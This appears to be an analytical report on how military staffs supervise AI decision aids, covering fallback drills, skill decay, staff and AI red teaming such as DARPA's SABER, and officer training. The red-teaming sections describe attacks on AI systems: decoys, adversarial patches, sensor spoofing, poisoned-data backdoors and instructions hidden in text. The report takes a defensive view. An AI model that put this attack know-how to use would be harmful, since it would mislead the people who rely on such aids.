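Suppose a staff need 15 minutes to switch to paper maps and voice reports. If the link fails for 20 minutes, switching leaves them only five minutes to work by hand before it returns, and they would usually do better to wait. If it fails for three hours, waiting is a serious mistake. They cannot know at the start how long the outage will last, so they need a rule, such as preparing the paper map at once and switching after ten minutes. A staff who drill only with long outages will switch too readily, and an enemy who jams the link for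 20 minutes in every hour could keep them constantly moving between the two systems.

Drills should also include a link that slows down instead of failing, to test whether officers skip checks as the queue grows, and a map that freezes without an error message, to test whether anyone looks at the time of the last update.

Chinascope, which translates Chinese publications, summarises a January 2026 article that calls for redundant links and mobile monitoring stations. Backup links help, but staff whose links rarely fail get little practice at working without them, so instructors have to switch the equipment off more often as it improves.

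Working by hand will be slower, so the drill should make officers decide what to give up. If a staff can examine 40 possible targets an hour with the aid and six without it, most of the targets will go unexamined when the aid is lost. The commander has to choose which sector or type of target to examine and accept knowing almost nothing about the rest. Officers can rehearse this choice in a classroom with a list of 40 targets and a clock.

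### Losing the skill

A manual fallback is useful only if people can still do the work. Bainbridge's argument about unused skills and the record of the Patriot crews are both reasons to doubt that they can, but neither shows how quickly a staff officer forgets how to plan a fire mission by hand.

The PLA's reasons for wanting decision aids make the problem worse. It sees them as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps, according to CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*. FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) adds that China uses AI-driven wargames and predictive models as a substitute for combat experience. When an aid is bought for these reasons, the officers least able to do without it will use it most. If they trained in simulations run by the same kind of software, they may have no independent idea of what a plausible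 battle looks like.

The argument is not unique to China, and it could be wrong. An officer who can work through many more situations with an aid than without one may learn more about the enemy, even while getting slower with a paper map. Judgement and procedural skills might well decay at different rates. An officer may still recognise an implausible plan years after forgetting the format for a fire order.

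A brigade could use a simple test to measure how quickly its staffs lose the skill of planning by hand once they have an AI aid. Before the aid arrives, each staff would plan a standard problem by hand while instructors recorded the time taken and the errors made. The staffs would repeat the test with equivalent problems after three, six and twelve months. Half of them would also spend a morning each month working without the aid. If their results held steady while the other staffs' results worsened, the army would know how fast the skill fades without practice and that a morning a month is enough to maintain it.

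### Bringing a suspect aid back

An exercise that ends when the staff switch off the aid gives them no practice in deciding whether to switch it back on, which may matter as much as the decision to switch it off. Simpson suggests that a single successful deception might permanently damage an enemy's trust in its AI. If an enemy does this to the staff, it can stop using decoys and they will still be working without the aid, more slowly.

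Before switching an aid back on, the staff need to test it on cases whose answers they already know, rather than rely on the passage of time alone. In the earlier abandonment example, the aid is right 95% of the time normally and 40% under attack, and an officer should stop using it when the chance of attack is above 27%. A correct answer is less than half as likely under attack as in normal conditions (0.40/0.95, or 0.42), so each one cuts the odds of an attack by more than half. If the staff now put the chance of attack at 90%, four correct answers in a row bring it down to 22%, which is low enough to switch the aid back on.

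This test is much too easy to pass if the enemy is selective. If the attack affects only one case in ten and always succeeds there, a correct answer on a randomly chosen case lowers the odds that the aid is compromised by only a tenth. The staff would need 31 correct answers in a row to bring the probability from 90% to below 27%, and even a sound aid would manage that only about one time in five.

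The staff should choose test cases based on the problem they suspect. If they suspect decoys, they can test the aid on decoys they have already found and on their own vehicles in similar woods. Old images with known contents will reveal some faults in the model but not a spoofed sensor. A backdoor from poisoned data is the hardest fault to test for, so the staff may have to wait for specialists or an older version of the model.

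The enemy can also stop the attack while the tests are running, so it is safer to bring an aid back in stages. First, it runs alongside the manual work without anyone acting on its advice. Then it searches for targets, but a person confirms each one through another sensor before anybody fires. The commander should set a time to review the temporary restrictions, or they may stay in place for the rest of the war.

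### An illustration: one morning in a brigade headquarters

In this invented scenario, a brigade is defending a river line. Its AI decision aid searches drone images and intercepted radio signals for enemy rocket launchers and recommends which to attack. Instructors have told the staff that the enemy may interfere with their sensors at some point in the week.

At 06:00 everything is working. The aid has found about four launchers an hour overnight. The staff check three of them with a second drone, and all three are real. A good staff write down the detection rate and the result of the check, because they will want a baseline to compare with later.

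At 07:00 the practice enemy switches on heaters and radios in dummy launchers in a wood to the north, and hides its real launchers under nets to the south. The aid reports nine launchers in an hour, seven of them in the wood. The brigade fires at three of them. The screen shows smoke and marks all three as destroyed. Enemy rockets then hit two of the guns that fired.

By 08:00 there are signs that the aid may be wrong about the launchers in the wood. The enemy has supposedly lost three launchers, but its fire has not slackened. An intelligence sergeant mentions that the remaining launchers in the wood have not moved, whereas those seen overnight left within minutes of firing. The commander should hold fire on the wood and carry on elsewhere, since nothing yet suggests that the aid is wrong everywhere.

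At 09:00 the staff look for a check that the dummies could not have fooled. More drone images would not be enough, and neither would radio intercepts, because the dummies have radios. The brigade's artillery-locating radar, which traces rockets back to their launch points, shows launches only in the south. A small drone flown in under the trees finds plywood dummies. The staff override every AI recommendation about the wood.

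At 10:00 they examine six of the aid's recommendations from other places and find that three are wrong. An aid that errs one time in 20 would get three or more wrong in only about one in 450 such samples. The commander stops using the aid to find launchers but keeps its map and supply tables. The analysts can search only two of eight sectors by hand, so they search the two that the radar points to. At 10:20 the instructors cut the data link for 40 minutes. The map stays on the screen, but its positions slowly go out of date.

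From 11:00, with the link restored, the staff test the aid on ten known cases. It correctly identifies all six real vehicles but still mistakes three of the four dummies for launchers. At noon the commander lets it search again, on condition that the radar or a close look confirms each target before anyone fires, and sets a review for 14:00.

| Hour | What the instructor would score |
|---|---|
| 06:00 | Whether the staff recorded how often the aid found launchers and how often it was right |
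| 07:00 | Shots at dummies, and whether anyone asked about the jump from four to nine |
| 08:00 | Minutes from the first available clue to the first spoken doubt, and whether others took it up |
| 09:00 | Whether the staff chose a check that did not share the aid's sources |
| 10:00 | The reason given for abandoning the aid, the choice of sectors, and minutes until someone marked the map as out of date |
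| 11:00–12:00 | Whether the tests included dummies, and which limits the commander set on renewed use |

Firing at the first three dummies may have been reasonable given what the staff knew at the time, but firing at a fourth after the enemy's reply would be harder to defend.

Some staffs should get a version of the morning in which the enemy really does move seven launchers into the wood. The aid again reports nine in an hour, but the radar now traces rockets to the north. A staff who hold fire until noon will lose guns to launchers that the aid correctly found at 07:00. That staff would have looked like the best in the brigade if the instructors had run only the first version.

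## Red-team doctrine for plans and for AI systems

A staff that doubts its decision aid has to find out, usually quickly, whether the doubt is justified. Armed forces have two kinds of specialist team that could help, and confusingly call both red teams. A staff red team challenges a headquarters' plans and assumptions, while an AI red team attacks an AI system to find out how it fails. The two developed separately, and an officer supervising a decision aid needs help from both.

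### Staff red teams and their doctrine

*Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?* (Gerber, 2026) traces American staff red teams to the aftermath of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Planners had overestimated the Iraqi security forces and not foreseen how far sectarian violence would spread. The Army responded by opening a school for red teamers, the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies, at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. Within a decade many combatant commands had red teams, and Gerber served on Central Command's in 2012–13.

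The non-binding Joint Doctrine Note 1-16, *Command Red Team*, followed in May 2016. The Federation of American Scientists' *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations* quotes the note's advice that red teams be "organizationally, physically, and intellectually separate from the intelligence function", with different people approving their work. The 2017 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Planning* added an appendix on red teams.

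A headquarters with a decision aid would also have to give its red team separate data, because a red team that reads the same fused map as the intelligence staff will fall for the same decoy.

American practice has since declined. The Army closed the school in 2021 without naming a successor. Oren (2026), in *Maximize Your Returns*, found 235 positions for trained red teamers across the Army, including the reserves, in September 2024. The Army's planning manual mentions red teaming 10 times in more than 400 pages, while the Marine Corps equivalent mentions it 61 times. Counting mentions is a crude measure of practice, but Oren also reports that red teams are now mostly inside intelligence sections, the arrangement the joint note warned against. Gerber adds that many commands have kept "red cells", but these play the enemy and do not examine their own side's reasoning.

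Britain's current guidance is the third edition of the Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021), which Wired-Gov was still promoting in April 2026 (*Red Teaming Handbook*, 2026). NATO calls red teaming "alternative analysis" and teaches it to ordinary staff officers at its school in Oberammergau, Germany. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026), updated in June, has an annex on wargaming but no chapter or annex on alternative analysis. A 2023 paper in The Forge noted that Australia's joint planning process left both red teaming and alternative analysis out of its guidance on wargaming a plan.

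### The main techniques

In an assumption check, the staff write down everything that has to be true for a plan to work, mark the assumptions the plan would fail without, and ask what would undermine each one. The NATO handbook (2017) illustrates this with Israel's defence of the Suez Canal before the 1973 war. Israel held the bank lightly, behind a sand wall 10 metres high. It expected 24 to 48 hours' warning of an attack, and expected the wall to hold up Egyptian vehicles for another 24 to 48 hours. It got nine hours' warning, and Egyptian engineers breached the wall with water jets in two hours. Israel had already needed to reinforce the canal side of the wall against water erosion, which was a clue to this weakness.

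The example lists 11 assumptions and marks eight of them as key. One of the other three is that Israeli intelligence could tell a false alarm from a real attack. Egypt had twice held exercises that led Israel to mobilise at great cost for nothing, and the handbook treats these episodes as signs that the defences were working. But a staff that has mobilised twice for nothing will be slower to believe the third warning, and the handbook says Egypt and Syria hid their preparations well. The example therefore did not examine the assumption most open to deception. A staff checking an AI recommendation could make the same mistake by accepting without examination the assumption that the sensors are working normally.

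Devil's advocacy means building the best possible case against a view the staff already hold. The University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies' *Red Team Handbook*, which says it is not official doctrine, tells the advocate to go back to evidence the staff ignored, look for new evidence, and then attack the original reasoning. In a premortem, the staff imagine that the plan has already failed, and each person writes down why. This is easier for a junior officer than contradicting a colonel, because everyone has been told to assume failure.

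The Army handbook also has a method for detecting deception, with the mnemonic "Mom, Pop, Eve, and Moses". The staff ask whether an enemy has the motive, opportunity and means to deceive them, whether deception would fit the enemy's past practice, how sound the evidence is, and how easily someone could manipulate the sources. They then treat deception as one of several explanations and compare how well each fits the evidence. The handbook recommends this when the stakes are high or a deceiver has much to gain. These conditions nearly always hold in war, so a staff needs a narrower rule, such as using the method before any decision that would be hard to reverse.

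### Whether assigned dissent improves decisions

The handbooks explain how to dissent and give examples, but examples cannot show how often a red team improves a decision. Gerber's own cases are more informative than most. In 2013 Central Command's plans assumed that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban after the international mission ended and that the Assad regime in Syria would soon collapse. The red team correctly doubted both assumptions. The Taliban took Kabul in 2021, and Assad stayed in power until the end of 2024. The planners accepted that the team might be right but did not write formal plans for either possibility, because nobody had ordered them to and nothing required them to show the commander the alternatives.

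So a red team can be right and still have no effect. Gerber does not say how many of the team's other objections were wrong, so readers cannot tell whether the planners should have listened more. Oren's evidence is weaker. It includes a retired general's recollection that red-team analysis helped the 7th Infantry Division in Panama in 1989, and an argument that red teams might have prevented the failures in Iraq. Neither case includes a comparison with a staff that planned without a red team.

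A devil's advocate may also be less effective than a sincere dissenter, because everyone in the room knows the advocate is playing a part. Adding a second person did not help in Skitka's flying task, but no one had told that person to argue the opposite case.

A trial would have to count the sound plans that a staff rejects because of dissent, as well as the flawed ones. Suppose that adding a devil's advocate cuts a staff's acceptance of flawed AI plans from 50% to 30%, and of sound plans from 90% to 70%. If one plan in ten is flawed, the staff will reject two more flawed plans and 18 more sound ones in every 100. This is worthwhile only if accepting a flawed plan does more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a sound one. That might be true of a strike near a hospital, but it is unlikely for a supply schedule.

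### SABER and the gap it addresses

A red team has to attack the software to discover that a particular pattern of paint makes an image classifier miss a lorry, because argument in a planning room will not reveal it. Researchers have known since at least 2014 that someone who controls an AI system's input can manipulate its output, but they have mostly shown this in laboratories, where they control the data and can see inside the model. An enemy may not know which model it faces, and mud or a poor viewing angle may spoil an attack that worked in the laboratory. As a result, DARPA's *SABER* states, the risks to AI systems on a battlefield "remain largely unknown".

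SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is a 24-month programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that aims to build an AI red team other parts of the Pentagon can copy. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that researchers have not fully explored how an enemy might combine different kinds of attack. The team therefore combines four kinds of specialist. Physical specialists make decoys, camouflage and printed patches, and adversarial AI specialists work out which inputs will mislead a model. Cyber specialists can break into a database to corrupt its images, and electronic-warfare specialists interfere with sensors and links.

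The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, thinks earlier work concentrated too much on the model. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he lists other weak points, including the sensors, the data links and the surroundings. The aim is to make the AI perform badly, so DARPA does not count an attack that merely crashes a computer.

The design has two nine-month exercises. In one, the red team attacks a self-driving off-road vehicle, and in the other it attacks a drone on reconnaissance or strike missions. Each exercise has four experiments lasting at least a week each, at the end of months one, three, six and nine. The organisers vary how much the attackers know about the system, from everything to almost nothing, and how noticeable the attacks are.

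Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, gives the formula for scoring the red team:

R = 1 / (θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C)

For the ground vehicle, *P* is average speed under attack divided by normal speed. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing the attack, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the θs are weights that add to 1. A higher *R* means a more effective red team. The goal is to raise *R* by 40% between the first experiment and the fourth.

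Suppose an attack halves the vehicle's speed, so that *P* is 0.5, while *T* and *C* are both 0.8. With equal weights, *R* is 1/0.7, or 1.43. If the team then finds a way to get the same effect with *T* and *C* at 0.5, *R* rises to 2.0. This meets the 40% goal, although the attack slows the vehicle no more than before. The score is still useful to the vehicle's buyer, because an enemy is more likely to use a cheap attack, but an officer supervising the vehicle would learn more from *P*.

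SABER also shows how little guidance the Pentagon had on red-teaming AI. A 2020 guidebook sets out six phases for testing a system's cybersecurity, ending with a full mock attack. In March 2025, Bastian wrote that no equivalent phases of red teaming existed for AI, and that no Pentagon organisation had proper guidelines for certifying and using AI red teams. NATO's alternative-analysis handbook does not fill this gap for the allies, since none of its techniques involves attacking software.

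### How far the lessons carry to decision aids

SABER tests machines that act rather than aids that advise people. Its findings should apply to decision aids most directly in target identification. The vehicle and the drone use models that classify objects, much as Maven does when it draws a yellow box, and a decoy or a corrupted video feed could fool those models or Maven. SABER's lessons about sensors and data links should also apply, however the aid uses the data.

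Lessons from the SABER exercises will carry over poorly to planning aids. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) rules out language models, so the exercises will not test attacks that hide instructions in text. Bastian told SIGNAL Media that industry was already red-teaming such models. But a company's test of its chatbot would not show a staff whether a false report in the staff's message traffic could fool its planning aid.

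The measures would also have to change, because an average can hide the kind of attack an officer should fear most. Suppose an aid normally recognises 95 of 100 vehicles, and an enemy makes it also miss all five launchers in one convoy. The aid still recognises 90, so *P* is about 0.95 (90/95) and the attack looks weak. The failure is also harder to notice than a self-driving vehicle's, because a vehicle that misreads the ground tends to slow down or hit something, while an aid that misses a convoy goes on working as usual.

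Above all, a test of a decision aid has to include the officer, because an attack that fools the software fails if the officer catches it. DARPA told bidders that the red team's effectiveness will depend partly on degrading the decisions of a person who watches the system and can intervene, although Bastian's formula has no separate term for that person. If SABER records those decisions, they could be the programme's most useful result for defence schools.

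### One recommendation, examined both ways

Suppose a planning aid advises a division to move its reserve north tonight because the enemy's main attack will come there. The aid reports 85% confidence and cites heavy radio traffic and drone images of trucks carrying bridges. The staff could examine the recommendation as follows.

| Technique | Question | What the staff find |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption check | What does the aid assume? | That the drones have searched both sectors equally, when they flew 12 sorties in the north and three in the south |
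| Check on sources | Which source is independent? | The images and the radio reports come from separate sensors, but the enemy could have staged both |
| Deception check | What would the enemy want the staff to believe? | That the attack will come in the north, if it is really planned for the south |
| Devil's advocacy | What is the best case for the south? | A patrol has seen growing stocks of artillery shells there |
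| Premortem | The reserve went north and the division lost. Why? | The reserve could not get back across the only bridge in time |

The aid's two pieces of evidence are weaker than they look, because a competent enemy would produce both in a feint. Suppose the staff start out thinking that attacks in the north and south are equally likely. They judge that bridging trucks would appear in the north 90% of the time before a real attack there and 80% of the time in a feint, and that radio traffic is equally likely in both. Together, these clues raise the chance of a northern attack only from 50% to 53%. The shells are stronger evidence. If the staff expect to see such stocks in the south 20% of the time before a northern attack and 60% of the time before a southern one, finding them lowers the chance of a northern attack from 53% to 27%.

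These figures are guesses, and the shells might be a bluff too, so the figures justify keeping the reserve near the bridge for another hour and sending three more drones to look at the shells, but not sending the reserve south.

An AI red team could find flaws that discussion among the staff would not reveal, for example that this image model often mistakes ordinary lorries with metal frames for bridging trucks. The team would not know that there is only one bridge. The staff might also ask a language model to play the devil's advocate, which it can do in seconds. In a Marine Corps test published in 2023 and cited by Oren, ChatGPT played the red team in a wargame and gave impressive advice that did not form a strategy. Today's models are far stronger, but one that reads the same reports as the planning aid still adds arguments but no new evidence.

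### Turning test findings into warning signs

An AI red team should give officers warnings they can act on. Suppose it finds that a patterned net cuts an image model's detection rate for launchers from 90% to 35% in infrared. An officer on a night shift cannot do much with that finding alone. The red team should warn that when the only images are infrared, a wood may contain launchers even if the model detects none, and that the officer should check it with radar before sending a convoy past. The warning should also include the version of the model it applies to, so that officers can discard it when the model changes.

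Some attacks, like this one, leave no visible sign, so the warning has to name the conditions in which to check. When an attack does leave a sign, the red team also needs to measure how often that sign appears when nobody is attacking, which it cannot do if it runs only attacks. Suppose a flickering label appears in 80% of attacks and 10% of ordinary cases, and that one recommendation in 100 is under attack. Of 1,000 recommendations, eight will flicker because of an attack and 99 for some other reason. The flicker is worth a second look, but an officer who abandoned the aid every time it appeared would be wrong in 99 of those 107 cases.

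Secrecy is another obstacle. SABER's exercises require a Secret clearance, and DARPA must approve anything its researchers publish. These limits are reasonable, since a list of tricks that work would help an enemy. But the officer in the example needs to know only when to use the radar, so a warning can leave out the pattern on the net. Without such warnings, officers could end up like the Patriot crews who went to war in 2003 without training on faults that tests had already found.

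SABER will give feedback to the teams that own the vehicles, but strengthening those systems is outside its scope, and its schedule ends with documenting methods of attack and estimating risks. Somebody else would have to write the warnings for officers. A staff red team would be a good choice because its members know which decisions depend on the aid. They could also use the warnings when they question a plan.

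### Objections about time and ritual

Oren, who wants red teams down to battalion level, concedes that they may make planning take longer. Gerber replies that a flaw discovered during an operation can require months or years of adjustment. This argument is convincing for a war plan that a command revises every year, but much less so for a targeting cell with 72 seconds for each decision.

Britain's guidance partly allows for this. According to the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre's *New Red Teaming Handbook published*, one set of techniques suits quick assessments under time pressure and another suits complex problems that need more deliberate judgement. A fast-moving cell can also debate rules in advance instead of individual targets, for example by deciding which kinds of alert always need confirmation from a second sensor. Gerber suggests auditing assumptions at every review of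 a plan and using forecasts to signal when an assumption needs another look. For a decision aid, that signal could be a new model or a sudden doubling of alerts.

Commanders may overestimate how well wargames test their plans. Gerber points out that a plan can do well in a wargame and still depend on a false belief about an ally's strength. The danger is greater when an AI planning aid and the simulation use the same data, because the simulation will then confirm the aid's mistake.

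The complaint that red teaming becomes a ritual is harder to answer. Gerber quotes a 2024 study by Data & Society, a research institute, which found that organisations often "enroll red teaming for optics". Gerber would require planners to present a red team's findings to the commander and record why they set any aside. American intelligence analysts have had to do the same with alternative explanations since 2015. Such a rule would have helped in 2013, when no one had to tell the commander about the doubts over Afghanistan. But a busy planner can comply by writing "considered and rejected" without considering the findings.

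A commander could test a red team by occasionally slipping a flawed AI plan into its work, along with sound plans that look odd. A team that has stopped paying attention will pass the flawed plan, while one that objects out of habit will reject the sound plans too, so the commander can't use its objections to decide which plans to doubt.

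## What defence schools teach about AI

A red team's warning helps only officers who know how to act on it, and most officers who learn to supervise an AI aid will do so on a course. A course can teach officers to use a tool, to understand how it works or to supervise it when it fails. An officer may write good prompts for a language model and know how engineers train one without ever having caught it in a mistake. American schools now widely teach use and understanding, but their public descriptions show much less practice in supervision.

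### From the academy to the war college

Starting with the Class of 2029, every first-year cadet at West Point takes AI105, an introduction to computing, cyberspace and AI. Cadets later take CY305, a core course with generative AI projects. West Point's *Advancing Military Leadership in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* lists "critical thinking" and the ethics and security of AI among its subjects, but gives no hours, no grading scheme and no exercise in which an aid misleads the cadets. Cadets who program with an AI tool will see it produce broken code, which is useful experience, but a program that crashes is much easier to notice than a decoy.

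Cadets at West Point who want to study AI in much more depth can take a sequence in AI and data engineering, starting with the Class of 2028, that ends with them implementing AI models themselves (West Point, *GY29 Redbook Appendix A*, 2025). West Point's *Instructional Memorandum* (2026) describes Mathematics for AI as the first of four planned semesters.

Majors at the US Army Command and General Staff College could take a new 48-hour elective, AI Basics, in spring 2026. Students learned how language models process text, then built an AI agent for a problem at their next unit and presented it to classmates. A Zambian lieutenant colonel built one to help soldiers understand doctrine. Hauck (2026) reports in *New Army Command and General Staff College course creates AI sharpshooters* that the instructors began by asking how many students knew how their rifle worked. They wanted officers to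 know AI as well as soldiers know a rifle, including what to do when it malfunctions.

The comparison with a rifle is good, but Hauck's account doesn't cover malfunction drills, though it has plenty on how AI works and how to build with it. The comparison also makes the problem look easier than it is, because a soldier can feel a rifle jam but may not notice when an AI decision aid fails.

The two instructors, Anthony Joyce and Timothy Williams, also promoted the college's one-day wargame, in which 32 officers practised supervision by checking and correcting an AI agent. The elective reached more people, but only 130 officers in a year when the college graduated 951, or about 14% (Hauck, 2026, *Commander emphasizes influence of a field grade officer at CGSOC graduation*). The college plans to move some of the elective's early lessons into the core course, and Joyce expects the number of students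 leaving with AI skills to nearly triple. If the wargame's short checking sessions moved into the core course too, every student would practise overriding an aid.

War colleges mostly use AI within existing exercises. The Marine Corps War College is trialling it in staff planning, wargames and decision exercises, according to *AI Enters the Classroom at the Marine War College* (2025). Such exercises can expose deference to a bad plan, as the Army War College's games did, but only if an instructor is watching for it.

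The U.S. Marine Corps' *Mandatory Completion of the Basic Artificial Intelligence Course* (2026), issued on 8 May, requires all active and reserve Marines, regardless of rank, to finish a 45-minute online course by 31 December. According to Marine Corps Times' *Marines mandate servicewide AI training by year's end* (2026), the course consists of interview-style segments with experts and some practice with a chatbot. The order aims to give Marines an "intrinsic motivation to continue their risk-informed experimentation with AI tools" in order to increase tempo.

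A 45-minute course is enough for awareness, which is what the order requires, but completing it is not evidence that a Marine can supervise an aid. When researchers tried different lessons on school pupils, a two-hour workshop looked more promising than a four-minute text.

| Course | Who takes it | Length | What students do with AI | What they have to show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marine Corps Basic AI Course | Every Marine, once | 45 minutes | Try a chatbot | A completion record |
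| West Point AI105 and CY305 | All cadets from the Class of 2029 | Two courses, hours not given | Learn to apply AI and do projects with it | Projects and assignments in CY305 |
| Army staff college AI Basics | 130 officers who chose it | 48 hours | Build an agent | The agent and a briefing |
| Army Maven operator course (planned) | Soldiers who will operate Maven | 8 hours | Practise with Maven | Not described |
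| Army Maven builder's course (pilot) | Mostly instructors | 5 days | Build data tools and applications | A final project |

Congress has required some teaching about threats to AI, but as part of cybersecurity. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists a section that adds AI to the Pentagon's cybersecurity training and another that requires a policy on risks such as data poisoning. An officer could learn from that training not to paste secrets into a chatbot without ever seeing a decoy fool an image model.

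### Training Maven's operators

The Army is hurrying to train people on Maven because units are receiving it quickly. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* (Stenson, March 2026) describes plans for a standard eight-hour, hands-on operator course. The Army also intends to teach Maven in the staff college's core course, its School of Advanced Military Studies and the school that prepares officers for command. Including future commanders is sensible, since they will approve strikes that others have prepared on screen. AFCEA, a defence communications association, quotes an Army official who wants captains and majors to become familiar with Maven before they encounter it in their units.

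The builder's course is five times as long as the operator course. In the first pilot, in May, instructors from 11 Army training centres learned to feed data into Maven and build applications on it. The Army plans an advanced course that would add a formal skill code to graduates' records, according to *MTC instructors develop advanced Maven Smart System skills* (Stenson, 2026). No similar qualification is publicly known for people who supervise Maven's recommendations.

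Building AI tools may indirectly help officers supervise them. An officer who has connected the feeds knows which sensors produced a yellow box and can check it against a source that doesn't rely on them. But building also creates more output to check. One participant, a retired logistics officer whose team writes operations orders, wants Maven to automate those orders by using an archive of old ones and reproducing the knowledge of more than 250 specialists. Whoever signs such an order would need to notice the problems that any one of those specialists would have caught.

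Less detail is public about allied training. In *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025), NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Stavanger, Norway, reports that selected staff learned to use the alliance's version of Maven in August 2025. They are a good group to start with because the centre directs NATO exercises, and people who know the software well can design convincing failures for everyone else. Japan's defence ministry issued its first basic policy on AI in July 2024. It warns of errors and biases and calls for human involvement, but a policy like this does not show how many hours officers spend practising.

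### Whether officers should start early

American leaders have strongly favoured early and wide use of AI. When the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, its portal for commercial language models, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told everyone in the department to use AI every day and said "it should be your teammate", according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. The department designed its free training sessions to build confidence in using AI. Confidence is a poor goal for training supervisors, since the Wharton participants gained it from a chatbot that was often wrong.

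In *Designing AI Integration*, Noll and McConnell value the staff college as a place where students can experiment on unclassified material without their names on the results, so mistakes do them little harm. They quote the chess champion Garry Kasparov, who concluded that weak players with a computer and a good process beat strong players with a computer and a worse process. If that holds for military staffs, schools should spend more time on how officers work with an aid and less on how well they do alone. It may not hold, because officers may not learn as quickly as chess players whether they succeeded, and an enemy is more likely than a chess opponent to tamper with the computer.

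The opposing argument is that officers need to form their own judgement first. In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, staff college instructors Ringquist and Thompson (2026) draw on Aristotle, who held that people acquire practical wisdom by repeatedly deliberating about particular cases. On this view, an officer who defers to an aid every day is practising deference and loses judgement, even if the aid is always right. A test of accuracy would not detect the loss until the aid failed. Ringquist and Thompson also say that officers who routinely ignore useful tools lack prudence. Their argument is philosophical, and they do not estimate how much judgement is lost for a given amount of deference.

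Augier and Porchia, in *AI in Military Education* (November 2026), want AI in the classroom but warn of three dangers, which they name with terms borrowed from medicine. *Never-skilling* is failing to develop a skill because the AI always did the work, *mis-skilling* is learning the AI's errors, and *deskilling* is losing a skill one had. They recommend teaching with AI in ways that keep students actively thinking.

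These terms help to settle part of the dispute, because officers face different risks at different stages. A cadet who has never planned an attack risks never-skilling, while a major who has planned dozens risks deskilling. Cadets could reasonably plan by hand first and then compare their plan with the aid's, while majors could use the aid from the first week but regularly work without it. This fits Aich's observation that good planners were quicker to spot an aid's mistakes. West Point's first-year course is consistent with this approach because it teaches computing, but having an aid draft cadets' first tactical plans would conflict with it.

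The rest of the dispute depends on whether using a tool teaches people its limits, which happens only when they find out that the tool was wrong. A staff officer who has a 60-page report summarised every morning and never opens it will learn nothing about what the summaries leave out, however early the habit began. The students who learned from missed alarms in the spacecraft experiment got feedback from an experimenter. Early use is therefore most valuable in a classroom, where an instructor knows the right answer, and less valuable in the daily office work that Hegseth's instruction mostly encourages.

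A staff college could cheaply test when officers should start using a decision aid. Half of a class would use the aid from the first week and half from the sixth, with the same total hours of planning. Both halves would then receive the same mix of good and bad recommendations.

AI can also give junior officers more practice at deciding for themselves. *Designing A Generative AI Platform For Tactical Training Of Junior Officers* proposes a game in which one language model plays the enemy, another acts as referee, and the officer makes a series of decisions and gets feedback. Both sides see only part of the situation, and the design allows for deception and delay. The game would help prevent never-skilling if the feedback is sound, but it does not teach supervision because the player has no AI aid to supervise. The designers could add an aid that receives the same deceptive reports as the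 player.

### Examining people and certifying units

CSET recommends that operators involved in lethal operations pass an examination suited to their role. The content of that examination matters a lot. Patriot's certification tables tested crews on speed and accuracy but did not require them to catch the system's mistakes. A written exam on automation bias would not test that skill either, since people can know that an aid makes mistakes and still follow it.

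Examiners could instead show the officer ten wrong recommendations and ten sound ones in random order, with enough evidence to tell them apart. To pass, the officer must reject at least eight of the wrong ones and accept at least eight of the sound ones. An officer who judges 90% of each kind correctly would pass about 86% of the time. One who catches only 60% of the wrong ones would have at most a 17% chance of passing, and one who rejects everything would always fail. At three minutes per recommendation, the exam would take an hour, which would fit even in an eight-hour course. As with seeded failures, examiners would have to tell officers the aid's real error rate.

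CSET also wants regular certification for units that use decision aids. Qualified individuals can still fail as a team, as they did on the Vincennes, so units need certification as well. Units would share their performance figures with data scientists and testers, who could then see whether the aid was getting worse.

Each unit would have a responsible-AI officer, modelled on the people who run safety programmes. This officer would pass on new information about the aid, teach colleagues and report failures to a higher headquarters. An AI red team could send its warnings to this officer. However, the post could become an extra duty for a busy captain, who would do little more than forward emails. A commander could guard against that by giving the officer time for the job and the authority to call for a check on the aid.

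The same officer would keep a record of incidents, including users' mistakes as well as software flaws. The record also needs to show how often the unit used the aid, because twelve errors in a month would be alarming among 100 recommendations but reassuring among 10,000. Even a careful record will omit deceptions that nobody noticed, so a low count during a war could mean either that the aid is sound or that the enemy is deceiving it undetected. Officers may also hide their own mistakes if reporting them harms their careers. The staff college's practice of letting students experiment without attribution would also suit incident reports.

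Training individuals will achieve little if their headquarters punishes doubt. A trained lieutenant may still say nothing when the colonel wants 1,000 decisions an hour. Ringquist and Thompson suggest that failing to guard against bias may be a fault of leadership, which would make the colonel partly responsible. Britain's defence ministry took a similar approach after the inquiry into the Iraq war. Its 2018 handbook *The Good Operation* tells staff that everyone can challenge a plan and explains how to do so reasonably. The ministry later set up an Office of Net Assessment and Challenge, which developed training in challenge with the Foreign Office. These measures were not designed for AI, but officers who are used to questioning a general's assumptions should find it easier to question the assumptions behind an AI recommendation.

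### When the model changes

An officer's experience with an aid loses some of its value whenever the supplier replaces the model. Suppose the old model makes ten mistakes on 200 test images and the new one makes six, only two of which are on images the old model also got wrong. The new model is more accurate, but an officer who has learned where the old one fails will not expect four of the new one's six mistakes.

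Current requirements mostly do not make officers retrain when the software changes. The Pentagon offers free training on each model in GenAI.mil, which is useful to those who take it. The Marines' basic course is required only once, and the order expressly does not make it annual. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Update to Marine Corps Common Military Training Requirements* has Marines repeat their non-core mandatory subjects every two years. Even that would be too infrequent for software that may change several times in two years, so a software change should trigger the training.

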